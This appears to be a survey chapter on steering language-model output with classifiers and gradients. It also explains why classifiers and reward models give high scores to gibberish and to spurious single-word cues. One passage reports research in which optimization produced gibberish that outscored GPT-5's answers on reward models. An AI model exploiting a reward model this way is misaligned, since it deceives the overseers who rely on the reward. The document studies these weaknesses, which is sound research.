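| GPT-2, best of ten | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Gradient | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Gradient, best of ten | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

For topics, the gradient clearly worked better than choosing the best of ten drafts, which helped little because few of GPT-2's own drafts were on topic. For sentiment, choosing the best of ten worked about as well as the gradient and didn't reduce fluency, while the gradient alone lowered fluency by 0.75 points. With 90 texts per version, a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance. Perplexity didn't reflect the drop and even improved slightly, from 42.1 to 41.8. Combining the two methods worked far better for sentiment than using either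 alone, and selection also recovered much of the lost fluency.

Dathathri and colleagues also used the sentiment classifier to reweight next words directly. This method is like FUDGE at λ = 1, but it considers only a handful of candidates and uses a classifier trained on whole sentences. Annotators found the right sentiment in 18.9% of the resulting texts, against 61.1% for the full PPLM in the same comparison.

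All the versions with gradient steps kept the KL penalty and the fusion, so the ablation can't show how much either safeguard contributes or how bad the text becomes without them. To support their warning about fooling examples, Dathathri and colleagues cite earlier research on fooling neural networks but report no measurements of their own.

### MuCoCO: thresholds instead of a fixed strength

PPLM writes from left to right and can't go back to change a word. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (Kumar, Malmi and colleagues, 2021) introduces MuCoCO, an algorithm that changes all the words of a sentence together. It controls the output of a translation or rewriting model, for example by making a translation more formal. At each position, MuCoCO keeps a probability for every word in the vocabulary, starting with all words equally likely. It then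 takes 100 gradient steps, each of which shifts the probabilities at every position. The current sentence consists of the most probable word at each position.

MuCoCO also replaces the fixed steering strength with a threshold. It looks for the sentence y with the highest probability under the language model, subject to a minimum score from the classifier:

minimize −log p(y) subject to −log p(a | y) ≤ ε

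With ε = −log 0.5, the classifier has to give the attribute a probability of at least 50%. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

L = −log p(y) + λ · [ −log p(a | y) − ε ]

For any fixed λ, the sentence that minimizes L also maximizes p(y) · p(a | y)^λ. The multiplier λ is therefore the steering strength, except that the algorithm sets it. After each step, λ rises in proportion to the shortfall if the sentence misses the threshold and falls if the sentence meets it, but never below zero. With the settings for formality, λ rises by about 3.2 after a step where the classifier's score is 0.1 and falls by about 1.2 after one where the score is 0.9.

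Kumar and colleagues avoided fixed weights because searching for the right value takes a lot of computation, and the choice is hard when the terms have different scales. A classifier's negative log-probability can grow without limit, while a measure of similarity between two sentences usually stays between 0 and 1. In their translation example, every fixed weighting improved one objective but not the other. A λ that changes during the search may still be large when the sentence first meets the threshold. This pushes the sentence too far and makes the search oscillate, so MuCoCO adds a damping term.

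#### Constraints met by bad sentences

In early experiments, Kumar and colleagues found that the search quickly satisfied the constraints with disfluent sentences. At each step, MuCoCO gives the networks only the most probable word at each position, then applies the gradient to the probabilities as if the networks had received the full mixture (a trick called the straight-through estimator). The classifier therefore accepted bad sentences even though its input was real words, so blended inputs can't explain the result.

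Timing may explain this. The search starts with all words equally likely, so there is no sentence yet. If the classifier's constraint already applies, the search can satisfy it with a few strongly formal words long before the language model's term has made the text grammatical.

MuCoCO therefore starts with a threshold, ε, so loose that any sentence meets it, and tightens it later. For formality, ε begins at 10, which requires a classifier probability of only about 1 in 22,000. For the first 40 steps, only the language model's term affects the search, so there is a fluent sentence to edit by the time the constraint takes effect. Between steps 40 and 80, ε falls linearly to −log 0.5, or 0.69. Because the threshold is logarithmic, the required probability rises mostly near the end, from 0.5% at step 60 to about 20% at step 76 and 50% at step 80.

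This schedule changes where the search starts, but not which sentences the classifier accepts. If a bad edit is the shortest way from the fluent sentence to a score of 0.5, the gradient may still lead to it. The language model's term may repair the damage during the final 20 steps. MuCoCO returns the intermediate version that satisfies the most constraints, breaking ties by the language model's probability.

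### MuCoLa: back to real words after every step

MuCoCO produces one best sentence and needs a number for every word in the vocabulary at every position. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduces MuCoLa, which can sample many different sentences and adjusts the embedding at each position directly. With GPT-2 Large, this requires 1,280 numbers per position instead of about 50,000. In the paper's tests, a version with vocabulary-sized distributions ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens even on the largest graphics processor, while MuCoLa could handle 500.

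MuCoLa starts from random words and improves all of them together for up to 250 steps. It combines the language model's term and the constraints in one number, the energy E, which has the same form as L in MuCoCO. Low energy means probable text that meets the constraints. Each step updates the embeddings e by

e ← Proj( e − η · ∇E + √(2ηβ) · z )

Here η is the step size, ∇E is the gradient of the energy, z is random noise and β sets the amount of noise. Proj replaces each resulting vector with the embedding of the nearest real word.

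Without the noise, the formula would be ordinary gradient descent, which settles at a low point. The noise turns it into Langevin dynamics, a method from physics for drawing random samples when only the gradient is available. In a continuous space with small enough steps, Langevin dynamics visits each point in proportion to exp(−E), so it returns a range of good texts instead of only the best one. The projection makes this approximate, because the search now jumps between words. MuCoLa begins with a lot of noise and gradually reduces it. The noise also produces the variety in the output. When Kumar and colleagues changed only the starting words, the diversity of the output hardly changed.

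#### Why the projection matters

Kumar and colleagues tried MuCoLa without the projection and found that most low-energy solutions were "garbled text". The networks had been trained only on the embeddings of real words, about 50,000 isolated points in a 1,280-dimensional space. Almost all of that space is empty, but the gradient can lead anywhere in it. If it leads to a very low-energy point between words, the program still has to convert that point into a word, which need not have low energy itself.

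Projecting after every step prevents this, because each new gradient starts from words that could appear in a text. However, if a step covers less than half the distance to the nearest other word, projection returns it to the word it started from. The search therefore has to move in jumps, but a gradient is only accurate close to where the program computed it.

The projection also treats each position separately, so it can ensure that "superb soup joy" consists of three real words, but not that they belong together. Only the language model's term in the energy can do that.

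#### A threshold is different from a maximum

Once the text meets every threshold, the multipliers fall to zero and only the language model's term, −log p(y), remains in the energy, so a higher classifier score no longer lowers it. A method with a fixed λ continues to trade fluency for a higher score even when the score is already 0.99.

The soup example shows how much this can matter. With a threshold, the target is the original distribution restricted to the texts that pass.

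| Continuation | Classifier score | Original | λ = 30 | Score above 0.5 | Score above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The soup was cold and we sent it back." | 0.02 | 70% | about 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The soup was good, if a little salty." | 0.60 | 30% | 6% | 99.9997% | 0 |
| "superb soup joy superb superb joy" | 0.999 | 0.0001% | 94% | 0.0003% | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the salty soup sentence and the gibberish both pass, and the gibberish is still as rare relative to that sentence as it was without the threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, only the gibberish passes, so the method has to return it. A threshold therefore protects against gibberish as long as some ordinary text scores high enough to pass.

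To reduce toxicity, MuCoLa required a toxicity score below 0.01, a level that a lot of everyday text meets. When Kumar and colleagues tightened the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 on 100 prompts, the text became less toxic and its perplexity hardly changed. In the full test, MuCoLa roughly matched DExperts on toxicity, with a perplexity much closer to that of unsteered text. For sentiment, however, stricter thresholds made the output less varied. When the researchers required positive sentiment together with a word that usually appears in negative texts, or the reverse, MuCoLa failed about 90% of the time.

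A threshold does little against spurious features. The complaint about cold soup on an anniversary could pass a threshold of 0.5 because of one word. Since the text is already fluent, the language model's term would then do nothing to remove that word.

Many of MuCoLa's 50-token outputs also ended in repetition, because the language model assigns repetitive text a high probability, which gives it low energy. The user has to fix the output length in advance, and generation takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary left-to-right generation. The classifier must also use the same embedding table as the language model, which rules out most ready-made classifiers. Kumar and colleagues had to retrain one with GPT-2's embeddings.

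### Diffusion language models and blended words

Gradient steering has become more practical with diffusion language models. These models start with a sequence of blanks, called masks, and fill in a few at a time instead of writing from left to right. At each step, the model predicts a distribution over words for every remaining blank, so a rough version of the whole text exists from the start. A reward model can score this rough version, and its gradient can adjust the distributions before the language model fills in any words.

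The blanks bring back the problem that PPLM had with the next word. Let q be the predicted distribution at one blank and E_k the reward model's embedding of word k. The simplest differentiable input is the blend, or soft token:

e_soft = Σ q_k · E_k

If q is split evenly between "good" and "awful", the blend lies halfway between their embeddings. It doesn't stand for "mediocre" or any other word, and the reward model's training data contained nothing like it. The model's score and the direction of its gradient therefore can't be relied on there.

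Alternatively, a method called APS samples a real word, the hard token, from q and uses the straight-through estimator, as MuCoCO did with the most probable word. The reward model then receives only real words, but its gradient describes how the reward changes near the sampled word, while the update changes the whole distribution. If the sampled word is "awful", the gradient is computed for a sentence containing "awful", even if "good" was just as likely.

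Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, define both errors as distances. The vocabulary error is the distance from the reward model's input to the nearest real word's embedding. The approximation error is the distance from that input to the blend. A hard token has no vocabulary error and a soft token no approximation error, but as q spreads over more words, each of them does worse on the other measure. Their method, EntRGi, mixes the two:

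e = (1 − w) · e_soft + w · e_hard, with w = H(q) / log K

H(q) is the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is, and K is the vocabulary size. When the diffusion model gives one word nearly all the probability, w is close to 0 and the input is almost entirely the blend, which then lies close to a real word. As the probability spreads over more words, w grows and the input moves towards the word the program drew.

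The formula handles an even split between "good" and "awful" poorly. The entropy is only 0.69, while log K is about 11, so w is about 0.06. EntRGi then feeds in almost exactly the halfway point between the two words, because w depends on how many words are likely and not on how far apart they are. The weight w reaches 1 only if all the words in the vocabulary are equally likely. Entropies of 4 to 6 are common in the early steps and give weights of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, so about half of the input is still a blend.

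#### What EntRGi gained

Tejaswi and colleagues steered Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, using a reward model with 1.7 billion. The reward model scores general preference instead of a single attribute, but the mismatch would also affect a sentiment or toxicity classifier, because it too was trained only on real words. At each of two temperatures, they generated four responses per prompt and recorded the highest reward. A low temperature makes the model choose its most probable word nearly every time, and a higher one gives more variety. The columns correspond to the three sets of test prompts.

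| Method | RewardBench 2, temp. 0.1 | JudgeBench, temp. 0.1 | RM-Bench, temp. 0.1 | RewardBench 2, temp. 0.7 | JudgeBench, temp. 0.7 | RM-Bench, temp. 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, no gradient | 0.18 | 0.00 | 3.05 | 2.99 | 1.65 | 5.11 |
| Soft tokens only | 2.19 | 0.68 | 3.33 | 3.95 | 2.30 | 5.45 |
| Hard tokens only (APS) | 2.95 | 1.67 | 4.72 | 3.62 | 1.87 | 5.11 |
| EntRGi | 3.07 | 1.73 | 4.90 | 3.91 | 2.44 | 5.70 |

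At temperature 0.1, soft tokens did much worse than hard ones, as expected if the reward model scores blends of tokens inaccurately. At 0.7, soft tokens beat hard ones on all three sets, and EntRGi's lead over soft tokens shrank to between −0.04 and 0.25, with standard errors of 0.06 to 0.30. Best-of-4 looks especially weak at the lower temperature because its four drafts were nearly identical.

These rewards come from the same model that did the steering, so a high value could also mean that EntRGi had fooled it. Tejaswi and colleagues therefore had a separate 72-billion-parameter judge rate the responses from 1 to 5. EntRGi scored 0.10 to 0.17 points above soft tokens at temperature 0.1, but only 0.01 to 0.03 above them at 0.7, a difference about the size of the standard errors. The ratings suggest that the gains in reward didn't come only from exploiting the reward model's errors, and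 that feeding the reward model blended words does less harm than the theory implies, at least at the higher temperature. The direction of the weighting does seem to matter, since the results were consistently worse than EntRGi's when they reversed it and used more of the blend where entropy was high.

They also tried one to five gradient steps before each word. They recommend three or four because they saw signs of over-optimization beyond that, though the signs are faint. On RM-Bench, with the same reward model, the judge's rating was 4.09 at one step, 4.14 at four and 4.05 at five. On RewardBench 2, the reward rose from 3.74 at one step to 4.90 at five, while the judge's rating stayed about the same.

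Each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the reward model, which makes the method slow. Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, found that EntRGi took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long as best-of-4 for a gain of 0.6 to 1.0 reward points, and they made it 2.8 to 4.4 times faster by computing the gradient once and reusing it for several words. They also found that when several blanks are filled in together, guidance can favor words that each raise the reward but don't fit together, because the gradient adjusts each blank's distribution separately. They compared the two words that the model would have filled in first at each step, and found at least one clashing pair in 58% of prompts without guidance and 90% with it.

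## Why a classifier accepts unreadable text

The 0.999 score for the gibberish about soup was an assumption, but real classifiers can score gibberish that high, mainly because their training doesn't determine what score nonsense gets.

### What training leaves open

A developer trains a discriminative classifier by adjusting its weights to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = − Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

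where xᵢ is a training text and yᵢ its label. Every text in the sum is a real review or comment. The string "superb soup joy superb superb joy" isn't among them, so two networks can have exactly the same loss although one gives the string 0.02 and the other 0.999. This hardly matters for a new review that resembles the old ones, because networks tend to treat similar texts alike. For a string that resembles none of them, the score is an extrapolation.

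With two labels, the softmax function reduces to

score = σ( z⁺ − z⁻ )

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the positive and negative labels and σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the logits counts. Suppose that each "superb" adds 2 to it. Three of them then give a score of σ(6), or 0.998, if nothing else in the text lowers it. A readable review also has to mention the waiter, the parking and the bill, and some of those words may count against it. A string that contains only praise has no such words.

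The probabilities of the two labels must also add up to one, so the classifier can't give a low probability to both. The closest it can come to rejecting unreadable text is to give each label 0.5, which is also the right score for a review with as much praise as complaint.

Even a perfect classifier would have this problem. Let P⁺(x) and P⁻(x) be the probabilities of the text x among positive and negative reviews. If both kinds of review are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

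p(positive | x) = P⁺(x) / [ P⁺(x) + P⁻(x) ]

Suppose the gibberish has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ among positive reviews and 10⁻⁶⁴ among negative ones. The correct score is then 0.9999, because anyone who wrote this in a review was almost certainly happy. But the division removes the information that practically nobody would write it. A generative classifier at least computes both probabilities before dividing them. At λ = 1 this loss does little harm, because the language model's p(x) supplies the missing information. A higher λ gives the score more weight than Bayes' rule allows, while the weight of p(x) stays the same.

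Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, notes that the softmax function's output depends on how far a text lies from the boundary between the labels, but not on how far it lies from the training data. His replacement multiplies the logits by a number d, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance to the nearest training example grows. For a text more distant than anything in the labelled data, d is 0 and the function gives every label the same probability. An ordinary softmax is the special case in which d is 1 for every text.

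### Nonsense that keeps its label

Feng, Wallace and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018). They deleted words from a network's input one at a time, choosing words that mattered little to the prediction and continuing as long as the prediction stayed the same. The remaining words could be uninformative, although one would expect the most informative words to survive. One network, which answered questions about a short passage, correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with "Colorado Springs experiments" at a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was cut to the single word "did".

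Across three tasks, the shortened inputs averaged only 1.5 to 2.3 words. The models' average confidence fell slightly on two of the tasks and rose on the third. People did much worse with the shortened inputs, and their score on the questions about passages fell from 81 to 32 out of 100. They also showed little preference for these inputs over ones that Feng and colleagues had shortened at random.

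The "did" example is a little less strange than it looks, because the network still had the whole passage and could predict the likely question from it. Such prediction is ruled out in another example, where the passage said where each of two football teams had practised, and the question was where the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl. Without the word "Broncos", the question could have meant either team, but the network's confidence stayed at about 0.9.

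Feng and colleagues argue that the networks stayed confident on nonsense because nothing in training had taught them to be less so. Versions of a network saved earlier in training behaved in much the same way, so late overfitting wasn't the cause. The mistakes also carried over between networks. When the researchers gave 150 shortened inputs from one network to another with a different design, the second network made the same prediction 81% of the time.

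They report similar results for sentiment, without figures. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) give figures in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* for a film-review classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model that developers commonly fine-tune for such tasks. They destroyed sentences by sorting, reversing or shuffling the words, or by dropping, repeating or replacing some of them. Crowd workers judged about 95% of the reordered sentences, which came from several tasks, to be incomprehensible. The sentiment classifier's average confidence was 99.75% on the original sentences and 99.13% on the destroyed ones. For example, it rated "a by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise" as negative with a probability of 99.96%, and with 99.92% after the words were put in alphabetical order.

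Keeping the same label is partly reasonable, because a person could often guess the sentiment of a scrambled review from its words. But the score also barely changes, which is a problem for steering. If a scrambled review scores almost as high as the readable original, the classifier doesn't help keep the words in order, and only the language model's p(x) does.

Classifiers can also do well without learning much about word order. Gupta and colleagues trained one only on shuffled sentences, and it still classified 92% of normal sentences correctly, compared with 94% for the ordinary classifier. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) found that classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, kept 75% to 90% of their correct predictions on several language tasks after the words were shuffled. In sentiment analysis, the classifiers relied on the sentiment of individual keywords.

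Gupta and colleagues tried three standard calibration methods on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. When a classifier is calibrated, its 90% predictions are right about 90% of the time. The calibrated classifiers still labelled nonsense just as before. This makes sense because calibration compares confidence with accuracy on real text, and nonsense has no correct label to compare with.

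Adding a third label, "invalid", and training on scrambled examples of it did help. The sentiment classifier then recognised 96% of destroyed sentences and lost about one point of accuracy on real ones. A recent case suggests that the label alone wouldn't have been enough. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) used a classifier to sort passages of fiction by the kind of space they describe, with "no space" as one of the options. Annotators gave that label to some generated passages, but the classifier tended to assign them a kind of space because its training data consisted of well-formed prose and included no such passages.

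### Random and optimized noise

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that high confidence on strange inputs can come from the design of a network. They studied networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, it therefore eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest logit and the others grows in proportion to α, and the softmax function pushes the confidence towards 100%. The only exceptions occur when two labels' logits have exactly the same slope, which hardly ever happens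 in a trained network.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, and text is even more constrained because every token must have one of the embeddings in a fixed table. A gradient method that moves embeddings freely is less constrained, and MuCoLa produced garbled text when it ran without its projection. The theorem also doesn't cover the attention and normalization layers in modern text classifiers.

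Hein and colleagues' results for images in the normal range of brightness are more relevant to steering. They gave each network images of smoothed random noise, then used gradients to search near each one for the image that the network classified most confidently. No pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the networks' average confidence in their top label.

| Training images | Real images | Random noise | Optimized noise |
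|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| Objects, 10 classes | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| Objects, 100 classes | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

All four networks were less confident about random noise than about real images, and most confident about optimized noise, which still looked like noise. Hein and colleagues then trained the networks to spread their probability evenly over all labels when the input was random noise. This worked for random noise, but optimizing the noise still raised the average confidence of three of the four networks to about 0.95 or more.

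The lower confidence on random noise fits a wider pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found on eight datasets that predictions usually drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is roughly the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a sentiment classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, it would be 0.5. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's constant terms determine the output. If all gibberish behaved this way, it would score about 0.5, less than any readable positive text.

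The evidence for text is limited, though. Only one of the eight datasets contained text, and it consisted of readable Amazon reviews by users who were not in the training data. Kang and colleagues also kept only the reviews that the classifier misclassified. Classifiers are often less confident about such inputs anyway, so this selection may explain part of the drift.

Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. The first is a set of digit images that they altered with gradients to mislead the network. These images were less familiar than ordinary digits but produced stronger signals, and the predictions moved away from the constant. They suggest that the optimization had aligned the images with the network's weights. The second exception is a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Speckled noise raised its estimates, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture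 as wrinkles. Something similar may explain the results with scrambled reviews. The word order is unfamiliar, but the words themselves are still familiar, so the classifier responds to them as usual.

### Gibberish that outscored GPT-5

The same contrast between random and optimized nonsense appears in recent reward models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on the score to search for high-scoring inputs, without access to the reward model's weights or gradients. Their main target was a Skywork reward model based on Llama, which had ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. They ran two versions of the search and tested the results on 100 prompts, with eight responses to each. They repeated the experiment on a second Skywork model, based on Qwen. The table gives the mean rewards, which are comparable only within a column.

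| Response | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Gibberish, first version | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Gibberish, second version | +43.78 | +14.81 |

On the Llama-based model, 97.6% of the gibberish responses from the first version scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, as did all 800 from the second version. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored +30.63, while a response made up of repeated programming terms and scraps of several languages scored +43.75.

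None of the random nonsense responses beat GPT-5 on the Llama-based model, and only 1% did on the other. Before optimization, the second version's output averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, so the search raised the reward by about 62 points. A developer who tests a guiding classifier on random strings may therefore find nothing wrong with it, although a search would quickly find nonsense that it rates highly.

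The high scores also depended on the whole response. The mean reward for responses from the first version was above +30 with all 2,048 tokens, but only about +7 when Zhang and colleagues cut them off after 1,792. This may be because the search had only received scores for complete responses. The drop also suggests that the reward model wasn't just responding to a few particular words.

Zhang and colleagues ran the search without a KL penalty, which amounts to an unlimited λ, so the search could produce text that was nothing like normal language. Their results therefore show the range of text that can score highly, which is much wider than the range ordinary steering would produce.

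### When nonsense overtakes readable text

A high classifier score for nonsense affects the output only if it outweighs the low probability the language model gives that text. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, each continuation has the weight p · c^λ, where p is its probability under the language model and c is its classifier score.

| Continuation | Probability p | Score c | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
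|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 0.90 | 0.50 | 85% | 8% | about 0 |
| Readable positive sentence | 0.0999 | 0.80 | 15% | 92% | 1% |
| Word salad | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.02% | 1% | 99% |

A higher-scoring text B overtakes a more probable text A when their weights are equal, which happens at

λ = log( p_A / p_B ) / log( c_B / c_A )

The positive sentence overtakes the neutral one at λ = 4.7, and the word salad overtakes the positive sentence at λ = 31. Between these two values, steering favors the positive sentence, as the user wants.

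The upper limit depends heavily on the score of the readable text. When the positive sentence scores 0.80, each increase of λ by 1 multiplies the word salad's weight relative to it by 1.25. If the positive sentence scored 0.99, the factor would be only 1.01, and the word salad wouldn't overtake it until λ was nearly 700. So strong steering is most likely to favor word salad when the classifier gives readable text only moderate scores, as may happen when the attribute is hard to combine with the prompt.

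The example has only one nonsensical string, but a real language model can produce a vast number. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Suppose that a million of these also score 0.9999 and have a probability of one in a billion each. Any one of them would overtake the positive sentence only at a λ of about 83. Together, though, they have a probability of 0.001, ten times that of the original word salad. Adding them to the word salad lowers the λ at which nonsense overtakes the positive sentence from 31 to about 20, and each further tenfold increase in the total probability lowers it by about 10. Above that limit, the nonsense would usually be a different string each time, so blocking particular strings would hardly help.

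A classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so once readable text scores 0.99, nonsense can score only slightly higher. Rewards have no such limit, and neither do the odds used by methods such as DExperts. The gibberish from Zhang and colleagues' second version beat GPT-5's answers by an average of 26 reward points. If responses are weighted by exp(r/β) with β = 1, a 26-point lead gives a gibberish response about 200 billion times the weight of GPT-5's answer.

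Even so, the language model's probability can outweigh a lead of that size. Suppose each token of the gibberish is about 150 times less probable than a token of an ordinary answer of the same length. Over 2,048 tokens, the log-probabilities differ by about 10,000, so a single gibberish response would overtake the answer only at a λ of roughly 390, or a β below 0.003. The factor of 150 is a guess and may well be too high, since the gibberish repeats itself and repetition is easy to predict.

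Best-of-n is even less likely to return unreadable text, because it only chooses among the language model's own responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a more typical mistake, in which a response to a math question scored higher than 99.8% of all the responses despite giving the wrong answer and ignoring the required format. The response was readable and laid out its reasoning in detailed steps. A separate measure of familiarity flagged it as unlike the training data, probably because of its format, so readable text can also be off-distribution.

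## The spurious features that text classifiers rely on

The complaint about cold soup on an anniversary fools the classifier because happy reviewers in the training data mentioned anniversaries. The classifier learned that association correctly, but it fails when an unhappy reviewer mentions an anniversary. Gibberish, by contrast, can fool a classifier because it is unlike the training data.

### How a cue enters the classifier

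Using any cue that correlates with the label lowers a classifier's training loss, even if the cue is not the reason for the label. A cue that is a single word is also easier to learn than negation or irony, which require the network to combine several words.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a simple model of how such cues get into data. Imagine a collection of reviews in which a word occurs equally often with both labels. Someone builds a dataset by drawing reviews from it, but whenever the word comes with a negative label, they throw the review away with probability r and draw again. For every positive review with the word, 1 − r negative ones survive, so the positive share is

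p(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

At r = 0 this share is 50%, and at r = 2/3 it is 75%. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't help, because the share stays at 75% and the evidence for it only gets stronger. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the result resembles what many kinds of human bias produce, not that people choose examples this way.

They also checked whether trained classifiers pick up these tendencies. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs labeled "entailment" if the second sentence follows from the first, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the first, and "neutral" otherwise. They gave an SNLI classifier one word at a time, with no other text. For the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to entailment, the classifier's average probability for that label was 14.7 percentage points higher than for the 50 words with the weakest link. The gap was 12.5 points for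 contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The entailment words included ordinary ones such as "there" and "near". One-word inputs are very unnatural, though, so the same words may have less effect in a full sentence.

### What one word can do to a score

Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers, makes the effect of a word easy to calculate. It compares how frequent each word is in positive and in negative reviews, and treats every use as independent evidence:

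odds(positive | x) = prior odds · f⁺(w₁)/f⁻(w₁) · f⁺(w₂)/f⁻(w₂) · …

Here f⁺(w) and f⁻(w) are the word's frequencies in positive and negative reviews. If "anniversary" is three times as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones, each use triples the odds that the review is classified as positive. Starting from even odds, one use gives 3 to 1, or 75%. Two uses give 9 to 1, or 90%, and three give 27 to 1, or 96%. A complaint that would otherwise score 10% reaches 75% if it uses the word three times.

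Repeated uses of a word provide much less evidence than the first use. A reviewer who mentions an anniversary once is likely to mention it again, so the second and third mentions add little information about the meal. Neural classifiers can learn to discount repetition, but they won't necessarily do so for texts that repeat a word more often than real reviewers do.

### How steering amplifies a weak tendency

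Suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally common, and that 3% of positive reviews and 1% of negative ones mention an anniversary. Before steering, the language model then mentions anniversaries in 2% of its reviews. Suppose the classifier has learned only these rates, so it scores a review 0.75 if it mentions an anniversary and 0.495 if it doesn't. The table shows the share of steered reviews that mention an anniversary, first when the target uses the score and then when it uses the odds, as DExperts does.

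| Target | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(x) · score^λ | 2% | 3% | 14% | 57% | 99% |
| p(x) · odds^λ | 2% | 6% | 85% | 99.9% | about 100% |

At λ = 1, steered reviews mention anniversaries exactly as often as real positive reviews do, which is 3% of the time. This is the result Bayes' rule should give, and a reader would notice nothing odd. At λ = 20, nearly every steered review mentions an anniversary. The share would already be 42% at λ = 3.2, the strength that DExperts used for sentiment.

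A real classifier also responds to actual praise, so the cue adds less to the score of a review that already contains some. If a review scores 0.95 without the word, tripling the odds raises the score only to 0.98, and at λ = 10 the share of reviews with the word goes from 2% to about 3%. The cue therefore spreads most when the rest of the text leaves the classifier undecided or points to the wrong class, for instance after a gloomy prompt. The language model gives praise a low probability after such a prompt, but an anniversary fits into almost any restaurant review, so mentioning one may be the most probable way to raise the score.

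### Single words

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) examines how a classifier internally treats such a word. In its example, film reviews often mention "excellent performances" or "stunning performances", so a classifier may learn that "performances" is itself praise and rate "lackluster performances" as positive.

The researchers planted associations in real data by filtering Amazon reviews so that "book" went with positive labels and "movie" with negative ones. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the filtered reviews. A network usually has similar vectors for related words. Before fine-tuning, the words with vectors closest to that of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture", but afterwards they included "disappointing", "flawed" and "fooled".

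The paper's spurious score measures this shift as the change in the average predicted probability of one label among a word's 100 nearest neighbours, found before and after fine-tuning. The score was 67.4 for "movie" but 0.03 for "film", which the researchers had not tied to a label. When they trained on unfiltered reviews, "movie" scored 0.09.

The classifier correctly classified 95.7% of reviews with the same bias as its training data. On a harder set, in which every review contained a planted word, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, little better than guessing. A proposed remedy, NFL (short for "doN't Forget your Language"), limits how far fine-tuning can move the network away from the original language model.

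| Training method | Same bias as training | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Language model frozen | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalty on changes to word vectors | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Penalty on changes to weights | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Only added prompt vectors trained | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unbiased data | 94.8% | 95.6% |

The two penalties also cut the spurious score of "movie" to 2.28 and 4.83. On a toxicity dataset where the researchers had linked the word "people" to toxic comments, the best version of NFL raised accuracy on the harder set from 50.3% to 80.9%.

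The same shift occurs when nothing has been planted in the data. In SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, "spielberg" started out near similar-looking names such as "spiegel" and ended up near "exquisite" and "remarkable". In the toxicity data, "Canada" moved from near the names of other countries to near "hypocrisy" and "ridiculous". The score is less reliable for finding such words than for measuring known ones. Of the ten top-ranked words in each dataset, six were spurious in SST-2 and five in each of the other two.

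### Sentence structure

Word overlap between two sentences can also be a cue. "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" have nearly the same words, but the second doesn't follow from the first. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second follows from the first in only some pairs. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) used HANS to test classifiers they had trained on MNLI, another large set of sentence pairs. BERT was right about 99.2% of the pairs in which the second sentence follows and 12.9% of the others, so it answered "entailment" almost every time. A large RoBERTa model scored 99.9% and 56.2%.

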